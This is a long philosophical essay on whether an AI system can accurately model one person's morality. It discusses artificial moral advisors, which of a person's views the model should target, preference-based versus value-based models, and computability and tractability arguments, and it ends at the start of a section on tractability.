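# Whether an AI can faithfully model one person's morality

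## What it means for a machine to share a person's morality

A personal moral model is a computer representation of one person's moral views that outputs a judgement or a choice for a given case. Since about 2015, several philosophers have proposed software that would use such a model to advise a person, or act for her, according to her own values rather than its maker's or a general theory of ethics. The proposals differ a good deal in what the software would do, but they all depend on the model representing the person's views accurately.

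Suppose a woman lets software make some of her decisions. It orders her groceries and books a table when she meets friends. When she is unconscious after an accident, it tells the hospital whether she would want an operation that could leave her dependent on her daughter. She cares about animals, fair pay for the people who produce her food, and her family, and she weighs them in her own way. She pays double for eggs from hens that live outdoors, except in weeks when her son needs money. She doesn't know what she thinks about fish. Her moral landscape consists of these values, their relative weights, her principles and exceptions, and her areas of doubt.

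An AI environment, meaning the software and devices around a person that act for her, has to model her morality correctly, or its decisions will not be hers, even if they are good. A program that bought only vegan food might do more for animals than she does, but it would be spending her money according to someone else's morality. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, describe a similar requirement, the "individual value alignment function", in which the system helps a user bring her judgements and decisions into line with her core moral values. They distinguish this from making her judgements morally better. A user with badly mistaken values could become a worse person by following them more closely.

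The requirement is stricter for software that acts than for software that advises. The woman can ignore a bad suggestion, but a grocery order may arrive before anyone checks it. Even for advice, O'Neill and colleagues doubt that a user could ever adequately confirm the match. The system's designers decide which options it presents and in what order, which can affect how she reasons. She cannot inspect most of those decisions.

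### Moral AI and the artificial moral advisor

The idea of fitting moral software to its user goes back at least to Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*. Their "moral AI" would monitor physical and environmental factors that affect a person's decisions, make her aware of her biases, and advise her based on her own values. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, quotes a description of the mechanism at length. The user gives a weight between 0 and 1 to each value on a list that includes autonomy, benevolence, not harming others, fairness, legality, environmental protection and family. The program scores each action open to her on how far it upholds or compromises each value, from 1 to −1. It then scales those scores by her weights and suggests the best option.

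A small calculation shows how much can rest on the weights. O'Neill and colleagues describe a woman, Flora, who is wondering whether to give up meat and whose grandmother has cooked chicken for her. Give Flora, with invented numbers, a weight of 0.9 for not harming others and 0.8 for family, and assume that the program simply adds the weighted scores. Eating the chicken scores 1 on family and −0.8 on harm, which comes to 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.08. Refusing it scores −0.8 on family and 0.7 on harm, which comes to −0.64 + 0.63 = −0.01. The program advises her to eat. Lower the weight on family from 0.8 to 0.7 and the totals become −0.02 for eating and 0.07 for refusing, so the advice flips. I.e., the program is only as good as Flora's ability to say whether she cares about her family to degree 0.8 or 0.7, and few people could say. (Most choices are less close than this one, and there a rough weight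 will do.)

Even correct weights would not be enough, because the program also needs information about how far a person counts eating a chicken as harming "others", and people draw such boundaries in places that designers don't expect. In an example from Klincewicz, John grew up among racists and is biased against Chinese people. He sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person. John gives fairness and benevolence the maximum weight, so the program may well advise him to report the officer. He doesn't, because in his eyes Chinese people do not count in certain situations. Klincewicz uses the case to argue that moral AI would not make anyone more moral. The case also bears on accuracy, because the program has John's weights exactly as he declared them and still gets his verdict wrong.

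Savulescu and Maslen have a partial answer, since their program would also adjust its settings to what the user does. If John keeps putting legality ahead of fairness, the weights shift, which would help the program predict him. But his conduct may not be the right target (the version of a person's morality that the model is meant to match), and he would presumably protest if the program gave less weight to his concern for justice.

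*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) developed the advisory part further. Its artificial moral advisor is software that tells a user which option best fits the user's own moral criteria. It adapts the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", who is perfectly informed and impartial, to the individual user. The paper starts from the ways people fall short of their own standards. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what material it is, or where the contents of the nearest bin end up. Someone with egalitarian principles may still judge people by racist intuitions. Even people who judge soundly may lack the willpower to act on their judgement. The advisor would mainly supply missing information and consistency.

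Giubilini and Savulescu's proposed AI would work in four steps, which they take from ordinary phone apps. An app that finds a cheap restaurant nearby takes in information about the city, models it as a map according to the user's criteria, marks the places that fit, and outputs their locations. This design draws on ambient intelligence, a kind of AI that recognises features of the user's surroundings and responds to them. IBM's Watson software follows the same steps in medicine when it takes in a description of symptoms, checks it against a database and outputs a possible diagnosis. Giubilini and Savulescu hold that the type of operation stays the same when one of the criteria is moral, for instance when the user wants a restaurant whose meat comes only from non-intensive farms. An existing app from the Humane Eating Project in the United States finds restaurants with vegan, vegetarian or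 humanely raised dishes.

Giubilini and Savulescu are right about the app, but I think the comparison makes the modelling step look easier than it is. "Serves only free-range meat" is a fact about a restaurant, and a user can filter on it as she filters on price, without the software modelling anyone's morality. But her criteria may conflict, for example if the vegan place underpays its cooks and the place with decent wages serves factory-farmed chicken. The model then has to include how much weight she gives each criterion and what exceptions she makes. Giubilini and Savulescu accept this in principle. Under their proposal, a strict utilitarian, who judges acts only by their effects on overall welfare, would get advice based on expected utility alone, and other users would get advice that gives expected utility as much weight as their own moral views do.

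But most people have no moral theory to type in. The advisor would ask them what they consider morally appropriate in different circumstances, store the answers, and work out rules from them. In the restaurant case, it would offer ethical criteria such as animal welfare or fair trade, record the choice, and apply it to later bookings. But one answer may not apply to every booking. A woman who picks animal welfare for a Tuesday lunch may not want to use it to choose the restaurant for her father's birthday dinner. Giubilini and Savulescu also imagine ready-made versions, such as a Catholic advisor with criteria from a Catholic moral expert. Such a version would model a doctrine, so two Catholics who disagree about a case would get the same advice.

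Two further features complicate the match between the advisor's morality and the user's. The designers would build in basic moral filters, so the advisor would not, for example, advise about killing or stealing, whatever the user's principles. Giubilini and Savulescu also expect the advisor to give counterintuitive advice at times, which they count in its favour. A utilitarian user might learn that she ought to give away most of her income, and would then have to give more or reconsider her utilitarianism. That seems a real benefit, but counterintuitive advice also makes errors hard to spot, because an overlooked implication of her principles would look to her just like advice from a model that has them wrong.

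Both proposals came before today's chatbots. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* applies the idea to personalised large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, notes that users already often go to chatbots for moral orientation, mostly quietly, though these systems weren't developed for that purpose.

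### Three questions that need separate answers

People who debate these systems often conflate three questions: whether a person's morality can be computed at all, whether a program can learn it from evidence someone could actually obtain, and whether the result is good enough to act on. Answering one doesn't settle the others.

Computability concerns whether any program, however it was made, would give the same moral verdicts as the person. Richter is among those who doubt it. One of his arguments is that somebody must decide in advance which principles override others in a rule-based program, and the program offers no way to discuss the reasons for that ranking. If he is right, there may be no complete program, though an incomplete one might still handle tasks like ordering groceries well.

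A person's morality may be computable but not learnable, because the right program might exist and the person might still have to answer questions for years before anyone could identify it. For example, Klincewicz's quotation of Savulescu and Maslen's scheme lists nine values. If each takes a weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there are 11⁹ possible profiles, or about 2.4 billion. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the candidates, so singling out one profile can take 32 answers even if every question is ideal and every answer reliable. That would take only a few minutes, but each exception that the person might or might not make doubles the number of candidates, so several hundred possible exceptions would call for several hundred more answers. Real questions are far from ideal and real answers are not fully reliable, so even more would be needed in practice.

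There is some evidence that a small model can pick up regularities in a person's moral judgments. *How To Understand Your Morality, Using Data* (Over and Greenberg, 2025), published online without peer review, reports a large American study in which each participant rated a set of moral scenarios. Over and Greenberg then used linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data, to build a small model of how strongly each participant values various principles. They found 15 dimensions that they say do a good job of explaining how most Americans respond. This does not establish whether each participant's own weights improve the predictions a great deal or only a little.

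Whether a model is good enough to act on depends on what happens when it is wrong. A program that gets nine choices in ten right will make about 20 mistakes in 200 grocery purchases, and the woman can live with the wrong eggs. The hospital asks once. Nor should anyone expect the mistakes to fall evenly. A model that has learned mostly from shopping will probably do worst in the rare cases where her values pull hard against each other, and the operation is one of those. (Some philosophers would add that a person shouldn't defer to a machine on moral questions even when it is accurate.)

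### Measuring the match

Outcome fidelity is how often the model reaches the same verdict as the person. If the person and the model judge the same 100 cases and agree on 85, outcome fidelity is 85%.

Process fidelity is how closely the model's reasons and steps in reaching a verdict match those of the person it models. A model can match her choices without matching her reasons. Giubilini and Savulescu observe that shoppers who care about hens may end up choosing by the pictures or colours on the packaging. A model fitted to such a shopper's purchases could learn the rule "buy the green carton" and agree with her every time she shops. If she then learned that the hens behind the green carton live in cages, she would put it back, but the model would still choose it. Researchers on a project described by the John Templeton Foundation want process fidelity as well as prediction. They aim to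 build a "mechanistic and detailed model of a person's moral compass" from audio journals, values questionnaires and decisions in hundreds of dilemmas.

Raw accuracy can mislead even someone who only cares about outcomes. If 80 out of 100 people say it is wrong to buy eggs from caged hens when they can afford others, a program that predicts this answer for everyone is right 80% of the time. A company could truthfully advertise the program as 80% accurate, even though it contains no information about any individual. That figure is the population baseline, the accuracy obtained by predicting the most common answer for everyone. The program is wrong about all 20 people who disagree with the majority, and they have the most to gain from a personal model.

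A score of 85% means little without a baseline, the accuracy the model would reach without the person's data. If the baseline is 80%, the personal data have removed a quarter of the errors (5 out of 20), but if it is 50%, they have removed 70% of them (35 out of 50).

People are also inconsistent. Test–retest consistency is how often a person gives the same answer to a repeated question. If the woman repeats 90% of her answers a month later, an exact record of her first answers would score only 90% against her second, so a model that scores 85% is closer to the realistic maximum than it looks. If a model scored 99% against her second set of answers, it would be sensible to check whether those answers had leaked into its data, unless her changes of mind were predictable.

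## Which of a person's moral views the model should match

An accuracy score compares the model's verdicts with a person's, so someone must first decide which of the person's verdicts count. People often do one thing, say another when asked, and change their minds when they learn more.

Consider a transplant surgeon who sincerely believes that race should make no difference to who gets a kidney. A donor kidney arrives, and two of her patients need it equally urgently. Joseph, who is black, has spent three years on the waiting list. Martin, who is white, has spent two. But Martin lives far from any clinic and was ill for two years before a doctor diagnosed him, while Joseph went on the list as soon as he fell ill. "The surgeon's moral view" of this case could mean any of four things:

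- What she does. A phone call wakes her at three in the morning, and she picks Martin. In close calls between a white and a black patient, she has picked the white patient 70 times out of 100.
- What she judges when someone asks her. The next afternoon she reads both files and says that Joseph should have had the kidney, because he has waited longer.
- What she would judge if she were informed and unbiased. Martin's late diagnosis is not in the files. She cares about waiting time only because it shows how long a patient has been ill, so if she knew that Martin had been ill for four years and Joseph for three, she would choose Martin.
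- What she would endorse after reflection. If she thought about it for a few weeks, she would conclude that one extra year of illness is too small a difference to settle who gets a kidney, and that she should toss a coin.

In this case, a model that matches one of these targets fails to match at least two of the others. Her behaviour and her informed judgement both favour Martin, but only by coincidence. If Joseph had received the late diagnosis instead, she would still have picked Martin at night, but she would have chosen Joseph if she had known the facts.

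The available evidence also differs between targets. Researchers can record a person's choices and answers, but they can observe what she would judge with more facts or after weeks of thought only by giving her those facts or that time. A model of those judgements therefore has to extrapolate, and a tester will often have nothing to score it against.

There is no agreed way to choose. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes people's preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, and concludes that it is unclear which layer should have authority.

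### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Engineers mostly use the evidence that is easiest to collect, which is what people choose. According to IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that a system whose behavior matches human preferences will also match human values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives the example of InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model from OpenAI. Its developers asked human raters to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, then combined the ratings into a single reward signal, in which a deep moral commitment counts the same as a passing taste.

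*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are a poor substitute for values, even for a single person. One reason is that choices alone may not reveal what a person values. A common model of imperfect choosers makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to exp(β·U(c)), where U(c) is how much the person expects to value the result and β is how reliably she picks what she values more. If a woman expects to value choosing Martin 1 point more than choosing Joseph, and β is 2, the odds of her picking Martin are e² to 1, or about 88%. If she expects to value choosing Joseph 1 point more, and β is −2, she is just as likely to pick Martin, even though she prefers Joseph and is systematically acting against her own preference.

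That second interpretation is absurd, but the choices alone don't rule it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler models doesn't rule it out either. The surgeon's case raises the same problem in a less absurd form. Her 70 choices out of 100 are equally consistent with thinking that white patients matter more and with thinking that all patients matter equally but having a bias she would be ashamed of.

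Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest treating people's odd choices as the result of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to decisions they deliberated over longer. This would discount what the surgeon did at three in the morning, which seems right in her case. But it assumes that the decisions she deliberated over longer better reflect her own views, and no amount of data about her choices could confirm that.

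Even her considered choices reveal little about her reasons. A preference in the technical sense is just an ordering of two options. A model given only her ranking of Joseph above Martin can't predict how she would rank two patients who differ in their criminal records. For that it needs her values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that values such as honesty or health are "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate.

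Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the preference model still falls short if it treats each value as a feature and adds up weighted scores, as in the scheme with nine values, because many values are not properties that a program can read directly from an option. To judge whether an act was helpful, a person has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act contributed to it. To judge whether an act is universalisable, she has to imagine what would happen if everyone did it.

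Their other main objection is that a single score always ranks the options or ties them, and people sometimes do neither. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may be unable to say which is better and still not think they are equally good. If she did think so, a slightly higher salary in one country would make it the better choice, and for many people it wouldn't. They cite experiments which found that people have such gaps in their preferences. They propose to model a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, then trades the values off against each other as far as she can in that context, and then decides. The middle stage can leave two options unranked.

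The best reply from the preference side is that this critique defines preference too narrowly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that preferences in economics are judgements that one thing is better than another, all things considered. If so, the surgeon's preference between Joseph and Martin already reflects her egalitarianism and everything else she cares about, even though it doesn't list those reasons separately. A model can also allow for gaps by giving each option a range of scores instead of a single one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept single scores for narrow tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost.

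In *What Preferences Really Are* (2022), Erik Angner disputes Hausman's account. He argues that economists don't use this conception, that they would be wrong to, and that preferences in economics don't need the kind of explicit definition Hausman wants. If Hausman is right, though, an all-things-considered ranking would be a good description of what a personal moral model should output. Engineers don't already have such rankings, because a choice between two patients made while sleepy isn't an all-things-considered judgement, and nobody has ready-made rankings for cases she has never thought about. The model needs information about a person's values to extend her rankings to new cases, so the critique still holds on that point.

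### The ideal observer, made personal

The idea of matching what a person would judge if she were informed and unbiased descends from Firth's ideal observer theory. On this theory, to call an act wrong is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, such as with disapproval. Giubilini and Savulescu describe this observer as omniscient about non-moral facts, omnipercipient (able to picture and use all those facts at once), disinterested, dispassionate, consistent, and otherwise a normal human being. The observer has to know every fact because Firth was trying to define morality, and he could not say which facts are morally relevant without assuming part of the answer.

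Giubilini and Savulescu have a practical aim, so they drop omniscience. Their advisor gathers only the facts that the user's values make relevant. They also drop Firth's requirement that the observer's verdicts hold for everyone. The advisor's verdicts have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", so two users with different principles can get opposite advice. They keep consistency, so the same criteria, facts and request always produce the same advice. The advisor has no emotions, though it can tell a user that compassion or anger would be appropriate. It is disinterested unless the user instructs it to favour someone. It isn't a normal human being, but Giubilini and Savulescu hold that the user and the advisor together are normal in the respects the user doesn't delegate.

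Their filter on facts makes the advisor less accurate. The surgeon has told the advisor that waiting time matters, but she has never thought about late diagnosis. An advisor that looks up only facts relevant to her stated criteria will report that Joseph has waited longer and miss the fact that would change her mind. Firth's observer would know that fact. A personal version of that observer has to guess which unlisted facts she would care about, which already requires a fairly good model of her.

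### Correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) contains the most detailed proposal for building such a model. It also starts from a surgeon who gets a call at three in the morning and has a few minutes to allocate a kidney. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want an AI that can tell him what he would decide if he were less tired, better informed and less biased.

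The researchers begin by asking members of the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not. They then remove vague wording and duplicates, add features that ethicists have proposed, and ask new participants to check the edited list. This produces separate lists of features that people consider relevant, consider irrelevant and disagree about. In early surveys, the vast majority rejected race, gender, religion, political beliefs and wealth. Almost everyone accepted urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance that the transplant would succeed. People disagreed about criminal records, mental health and the number of dependants.

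Next, the researchers estimate how much each feature counts by constructing conflicts in which, say, one feature favours patient A and two others favour patient B. Participants choose a patient or flip a coin. The researchers don't ask for the weights directly because people seem to be better at naming relevant features than at reporting their weights. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg read a coin flip as a sign that the participant sees no significant difference, but it could also mean that she sees large differences and can't rank them, as in the choice between two countries. A model that treats the two alike will go wrong when one patient's case becomes slightly stronger, because that should break a tie but might not be enough to decide between patients she couldn't rank.

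The researchers then use machine learning to find which features influence each person's choices and how those features interact. They train the model on some of the choices and test it on others. So far, it models the judgments people make when asked.

The corrections turn a model of a person's judgements into a model of what that person would judge under better conditions. To measure the effect of ignorance, the researchers give participants different amounts of information and see how much their judgements shift. To detect confusion, they vary the number of features or patients shown. If a feature carries great weight when a participant sees nine features but little when she sees three, the clutter may have confused her. To correct for bias, they hide features like race from the model. A postcode can still indicate race, so they then compare how often black and white patients who are otherwise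 alike would get a kidney.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's precedent for this kind of extrapolation is an opinion of the American judge Thurgood Marshall, who argued in 1976 that the public would reject the death penalty if it knew more about it. They report that a study from the same year confirmed this. But Marshall's hypothesis was about the public as a whole. A personal model has to predict whether a particular person would change their mind, and a shift in average opinion doesn't show that.

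Corrections also raise a philosophical problem, because each one needs a standard for what counts as an error. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they are not imposing one. They argue that most people agree moral judgements shouldn't rest on ignorance, confusion or bias, and criticise other people's judgements on those grounds, so the corrections only help people apply their own standards. The strength of this argument depends on the correction.

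It holds up well for ignorance. If someone tells the surgeon about Martin's late diagnosis, and she changes her verdict and agrees that the fact was relevant, then the standard was hers. Confusion is a less clear case because, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit, it can be hard to distinguish from sensitivity to context. In their example, having many children may count in a patient's favour, but much less if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. Someone whose weights change for that kind of reason isn't confused, and "correcting" her would make the model worse.

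The claim looks weakest for bias. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg define bias broadly enough to include favouritism towards one's family and friends. Many people would say that a mother who gave her own child no priority over a stranger's was failing as a mother. If a woman pays less for her eggs when her son needs money, that favouritism is one of her values, and a model corrected to remove it would no longer represent her. The list of irrelevant features also comes from a majority of survey participants. A person who thinks that rich patients should wait longer, because they can afford good care in the meantime, holds an unusual view. It may well be her considered view, but a model that isn't given patients' wealth can't represent it.

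Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg could fairly answer that a surgeon who allocates public kidneys shouldn't favour her relatives, and that almost every surgeon would agree. They call their method "artificial improved democracy", and for hospital policy a majority's idea of bias may be the right one. A personal model could instead let each person list the features that shouldn't influence her. The transplant surgeon would list race, so correcting for race would be faithful to her. This doesn't help with Klincewicz's John, who gives fairness the maximum weight but doesn't think it covers Chinese people. His list would leave out the bias that most people would want to correct, and it isn't clear whether his commitment to fairness makes this a mistake by his own standards.

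Some writers would impose a standard openly. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, calls for a non-negotiable "objective floor" and accepts that it would rule out a vast number of actual human preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes a milder arrangement, in which users adjust a model to their liking within limits that a community sets. Such limits may well be justified, but designers should apply them as a separate check on the personal model's output, so that the user can tell whether a refusal comes from her own values or someone else's.

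### What she would endorse after reflection

A person with better facts and fewer biases might still hold moral views that conflict. John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium describes how she would have to resolve this. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she adjusts her principles and her judgements about cases until they agree, within a single moral outlook. For example, the surgeon's principle that the longest wait comes first conflicts with her judgement that Martin's undiagnosed years should count, so she changes the principle to put whoever has been ill longest first. Wide reflective equilibrium also requires her to weigh rival outlooks. She might consider a utilitarian view that gives the kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life from it, and an egalitarian view that favours a lottery, and then decide to toss a coin.

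Giubilini and Savulescu think that their advisor could help with both. Their utilitarian user, advised to give away most of her income, might decide to give a third instead, or switch to a milder utilitarianism that requires her to help others only when she doesn't have to sacrifice too much. This is plausible, but the advisor would then help to produce the views it is supposed to match. Giubilini and Savulescu even say that it might ideally be a "persuader". *Constructive Alignment* warns that if we test only whether a system satisfies the preferences people express, we can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that shapes what they come to want. A fairer test would compare the model's predictions with conclusions the person reached without its help.

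Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, offers a way to define the end point of reflection without waiting for it. He describes morality as an "abstracted idealized dynamic", by which he means a computation that a person's brain carries out imperfectly. He compares this to a pocket calculator that multiplies 19 by 103 and shows 1959 instead of 1957 because a cosmic ray hit a circuit. The calculator has broken no law of physics, so its answer is an error only relative to the multiplication that people take it to be performing. In the same way, a person's judgement can be wrong relative to the computation that she is trying to carry out. Yudkowsky adds that a moral question can have an answer that nobody has worked out yet. For example, someone might see a slave being whipped and think nothing of it, then go home, imagine being the slave, and conclude, without learning any new facts about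 the outside world, that slavery is wrong.

Yudkowsky expected different people's computations to agree to a considerable extent, so applying the idea to one person's morality is an extension of it, though a natural one. On this view, a personal moral model should match the process that generates the surgeon's verdicts when that process runs without faults, including how it would revise itself.

The objection is that there may be no fact about which process that is. Engineers designed the calculator to multiply, so everyone knows what would count as a fault, but nobody designed the surgeon. Her brain could be described as carrying out an impartial computation that a racial bias disturbs, or as carrying out a biased one correctly, and her dispositions may not settle which description is right. Her reflection may also have more than one end point. If she hears the case for lotteries first,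 she may settle on tossing a coin. If she first spends an afternoon with Martin's three children, she may decide that dependants matter, and later find the case for lotteries cold. Either view could be coherent and stable, and she might keep it whatever further arguments she heard.

One of Yudkowsky's readers replied to this objection that the relevant computation is whatever a person's brain is doing when she asks herself what she should do, since she could hardly mean anything else by "should". This seems true, but it leaves open how to separate the computation from its faults. A more modest answer is that every model of a physical system idealises, and bridges stand up even though engineers' models of them are imperfect. This answer helps where the possible idealisations agree. No matter how the surgeon reflects, she will very probably conclude that race shouldn't count, so a model can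 safely attribute that view to her. Where different ways of reflecting lead to different verdicts, as with the coin and the children, her morality may have no answer yet, and a faithful model should represent the question as unsettled.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes that a personal advisor should raise such problems with the user. It would reason with her and press her on discrepancies between the values she states, the values she aspires to and what she does. The surgeon would learn about her 70 choices out of 100 and could say whether they express anything she believes. This suits an advisor with time to talk, but a program that has to allocate the kidney at three in the morning can't wait for her answer, so its designers have to choose in advance which of her views it should match.

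## Whether moral judgement can be computed

Once designers have chosen which of the surgeon's views to match, they need a program whose verdicts agree with it. Some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that no such program could exist, or that no computer could finish running it. Most of them had in mind something more ambitious than a model of one person, such as a machine that is itself a moral agent or one that applies an ethical theory perfectly. An argument against those machines can succeed without showing that a model of the surgeon is impossible.

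### Judgement without rules

In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argued that nobody can codify what a good person knows. On his account, a kind person sees what a situation calls for rather than deriving it from a rule about kindness. If she tried to write what she knows as a list of rules, a case would eventually turn up in which following the list mechanically would strike her as wrong. She could add an exception, but the longer list would eventually fail in the same way. McDowell thought people resist this conclusion because they assume consistent judgement must have a statable rule behind it. He drew on Wittgenstein to argue that even continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8 doesn't work that way.

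Jonathan Dancy's particularism offers an explanation of why the lists fail. Marrone (2021), who criticises the view in *A particularistic moral mind*, summarises it as the view that there are no general moral principles and that acting morally isn't a matter of applying principles to cases. One of Dancy's examples is a borrowed book. Normally, having borrowed a book from someone is a reason to give it back to him. But if you find out that he stole it from a library, you have no reason to give it back to him, rather than a weak reason outweighed by a stronger one to return it to the library. A feature that usually counts in favour of an action can even count against it. That a remark would make people laugh is usually a reason to make it, but if they would be laughing at a grieving colleague, the laughter makes it worse.

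The argument assumes that what a feature contributes depends on the rest of the case, and that no finite list of principles can state all of these dependencies. If both premises are true, the verdicts of a program made of stated moral principles will eventually differ from those of any competent person. With Savulescu and Maslen's scheme of fixed weights, this would happen early on.

But a program doesn't have to contain moral principles. A learned classifier is a program that adjusts its numerical settings until its outputs match a set of labelled examples. Those settings store what it has learned. (Today's language models are much larger programs of a related kind.) Dancy himself suggested in 1999 that neural networks, the usual kind of learned classifier, might show how people can learn right from wrong without principles. Churchland (1998) had already sketched an account of moral knowledge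 and learning in terms of neural networks, and the essay *Rules* explores such models as an account of how people store moral knowledge and apply it in real time.

*Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (Guarini, 2006) tested Dancy's suggestion with a neural network that learned to classify moral cases without using moral principles. The simulations showed that non-trivial classification "might be possible" this way, but that reclassification was "more problematic".

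That failure matters for a personal model because people reclassify cases. Someone who condemns an act may hear about a similar act that she accepts, and change her mind about the first without learning any new facts about it. To do this, she has to decide which differences between the two cases matter. Her answer (say, "neither person had agreed to it") looks a lot like a principle. A network that only maps descriptions to verdicts has no step for working out which differences matter.

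*Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) describes a later network in more detail. The network reads a case one phrase at a time. The phrases state who acts, whether that person kills someone or allows someone to die, and the motives and consequences. In one sample case, Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and many innocent lives are saved. The network has 24 internal units, and after each phrase it copies their values into a working memory so that it can read the next phrase in context. After the last phrase, it should output 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

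Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. In eight of the training cases, someone escapes an imposed burden, four times by killing and four times by allowing someone to die. Guarini labelled the killings impermissible and the other four cases permissible. The network then matched these labels in all 66 test cases of the two types. So a small network can extend a pattern of verdicts to new cases without anyone stating the pattern.

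Guarini also looked at how the network classified cases, and the results fit poorly with Dancy's view. The training cases never included a bare "Jack kills Jill", but the network classified it as impermissible. When Guarini replaced the verb with a meaningless blank and kept the escape from a burden, the network answered "permissible". Killing seemed to push every case towards "impermissible" and escaping a burden towards "permissible", by amounts that varied. Guarini calls this a weak contributory standard, under which the direction of a feature's influence is fixed but its strength depends on the circumstances. Planning may make a killing in a bank robbery worse, but may make one in a war of self-defence less bad by keeping it under control. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* also raises doubts about whether neural networks fit Dancy's particularism.

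This evidence is weaker than it looks. Guarini chose the verdicts, and if they already followed contributory standards, the network may just have recovered those standards. A network trained on cases like the borrowed book might have learned something messier. The experiment also involved only two characters, two acts and a few motives and consequences, and its verdicts were not a record of any particular person's judgements.

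A defender of McDowell could reply that a trained network is a finite set of instructions, so if it matched a person, someone would have codified her judgement. That would seem right in one sense, but McDowell is concerned with standards that are what Guarini calls "surveyable", meaning short enough for a person to use as a premise in her reasoning. McDowell and Dancy could be right that no surveyable list captures a person's morality, even if a long list of numbers that nobody could reason with does.

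The reply works only if the person's verdicts have some pattern. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, explains why with the "no free lunch" theorem, using three days of sunny or rainy weather as an example. The same arithmetic applies to three yes-or-no moral cases. There are eight possible sets of answers, and if a person is equally likely to have any of them, knowing her first two answers doesn't help predict her third, so every method of predicting it is right half the time on average. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith put a similar challenge to particularists, arguing that if moral verdicts had no pattern, nobody could have learned to make them from a finite number of examples. People do learn, and their friends can often predict what they will say, so there must be some pattern. Experiments would have to show how much of it a program can learn.

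### What the halting problem rules out

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues from a limit that applies to all computers. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can take any other program and its input and always determine correctly whether that program will eventually stop. For example, a program that starts at 1 and keeps adding 1 until it reaches 100 will stop, but one that must continue until it reaches a negative number will run forever.

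The proof supposes that the checker exists and uses it to build a contrary program. The contrary program takes the text of some program and runs the checker to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. It then does the opposite, running forever if the checker outputs "it stops" and stopping if the checker outputs "it runs forever". When the contrary program is given its own text, whatever the checker predicts about it will be false, so a checker that is always right is impossible.

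Passamonti applies this to machines that infer their moral principles from data. He takes a moral question to be whether an action has some moral property, such as being permissible, and whether it is consistent with the machine's prior commitments. His example is a military drone committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. After it decides to strike an airbase, civilians gather next to the base, so it has to evaluate the strike again. If this calculation never ends, the old decision stands, and the drone strikes without having reached a decision about the new situation. A separate "Moral Checking Machine" would have to determine in advance whether the calculation will end, and Passamonti argues that the halting problem makes this impossible. He also holds that a moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in all circumstances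 and in time, so he concludes that these machines can't be moral agents, whatever kind of machine learning they use.

If the argument were sound, nobody could be certain in advance that such a machine would always reach a decision, but its verdicts could still be right, and could still match a particular person's. Passamonti himself accepts that the drone could compute some of its decisions.

The argument seems to fail even on its own terms, because Turing's theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for every program. Designers just need a guarantee about the program they build, and they can choose one for which the guarantee is easy. For example, Guarini's network does fewer than a thousand multiplications for each phrase and stops after the last phrase. Anyone can work out its running time in advance, even though it learned its verdicts from data, as Passamonti's argument requires.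 If a program has to search through possibilities without a fixed end, its designers can add a timer and a default. Passamonti's drone kills the civilians because its default is "carry on", and "abort" would have been just as easy to program.

A timer guarantees an answer, but not the right one. The right answers for one person must be computable, however, because a person can distinguish only finitely many situations in a lifetime, and a function can be uncomputable only if it has infinitely many possible inputs. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features describe every case the surgeon will ever face, and that she has a settled verdict on each of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations. A table that lists her verdict for each combination is a program that matches her perfectly. More features would make the table longer, but it would still be finite.

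Nobody could ask her a million questions, though, and with 300 features the table would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. It is easy to show that a matching program exists, but a usable one has to be much smaller than the table, and someone has to find it.

The theory of computation does limit how people can check personal models. Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, implies that no single tool can determine, for every program, whether its verdicts would always match a given specification. A company that sells personal models can instead restrict itself to programs that are easier to analyse, and it can test each model on a sample of cases.

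### Too many plans to compare

A program may be certain to finish and still take longer than anyone can wait. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. If the steps double with each extra item, the problem is intractable. Stenseke asks which problems in ethics are tractable and finds computational difficulties with nearly all of them.

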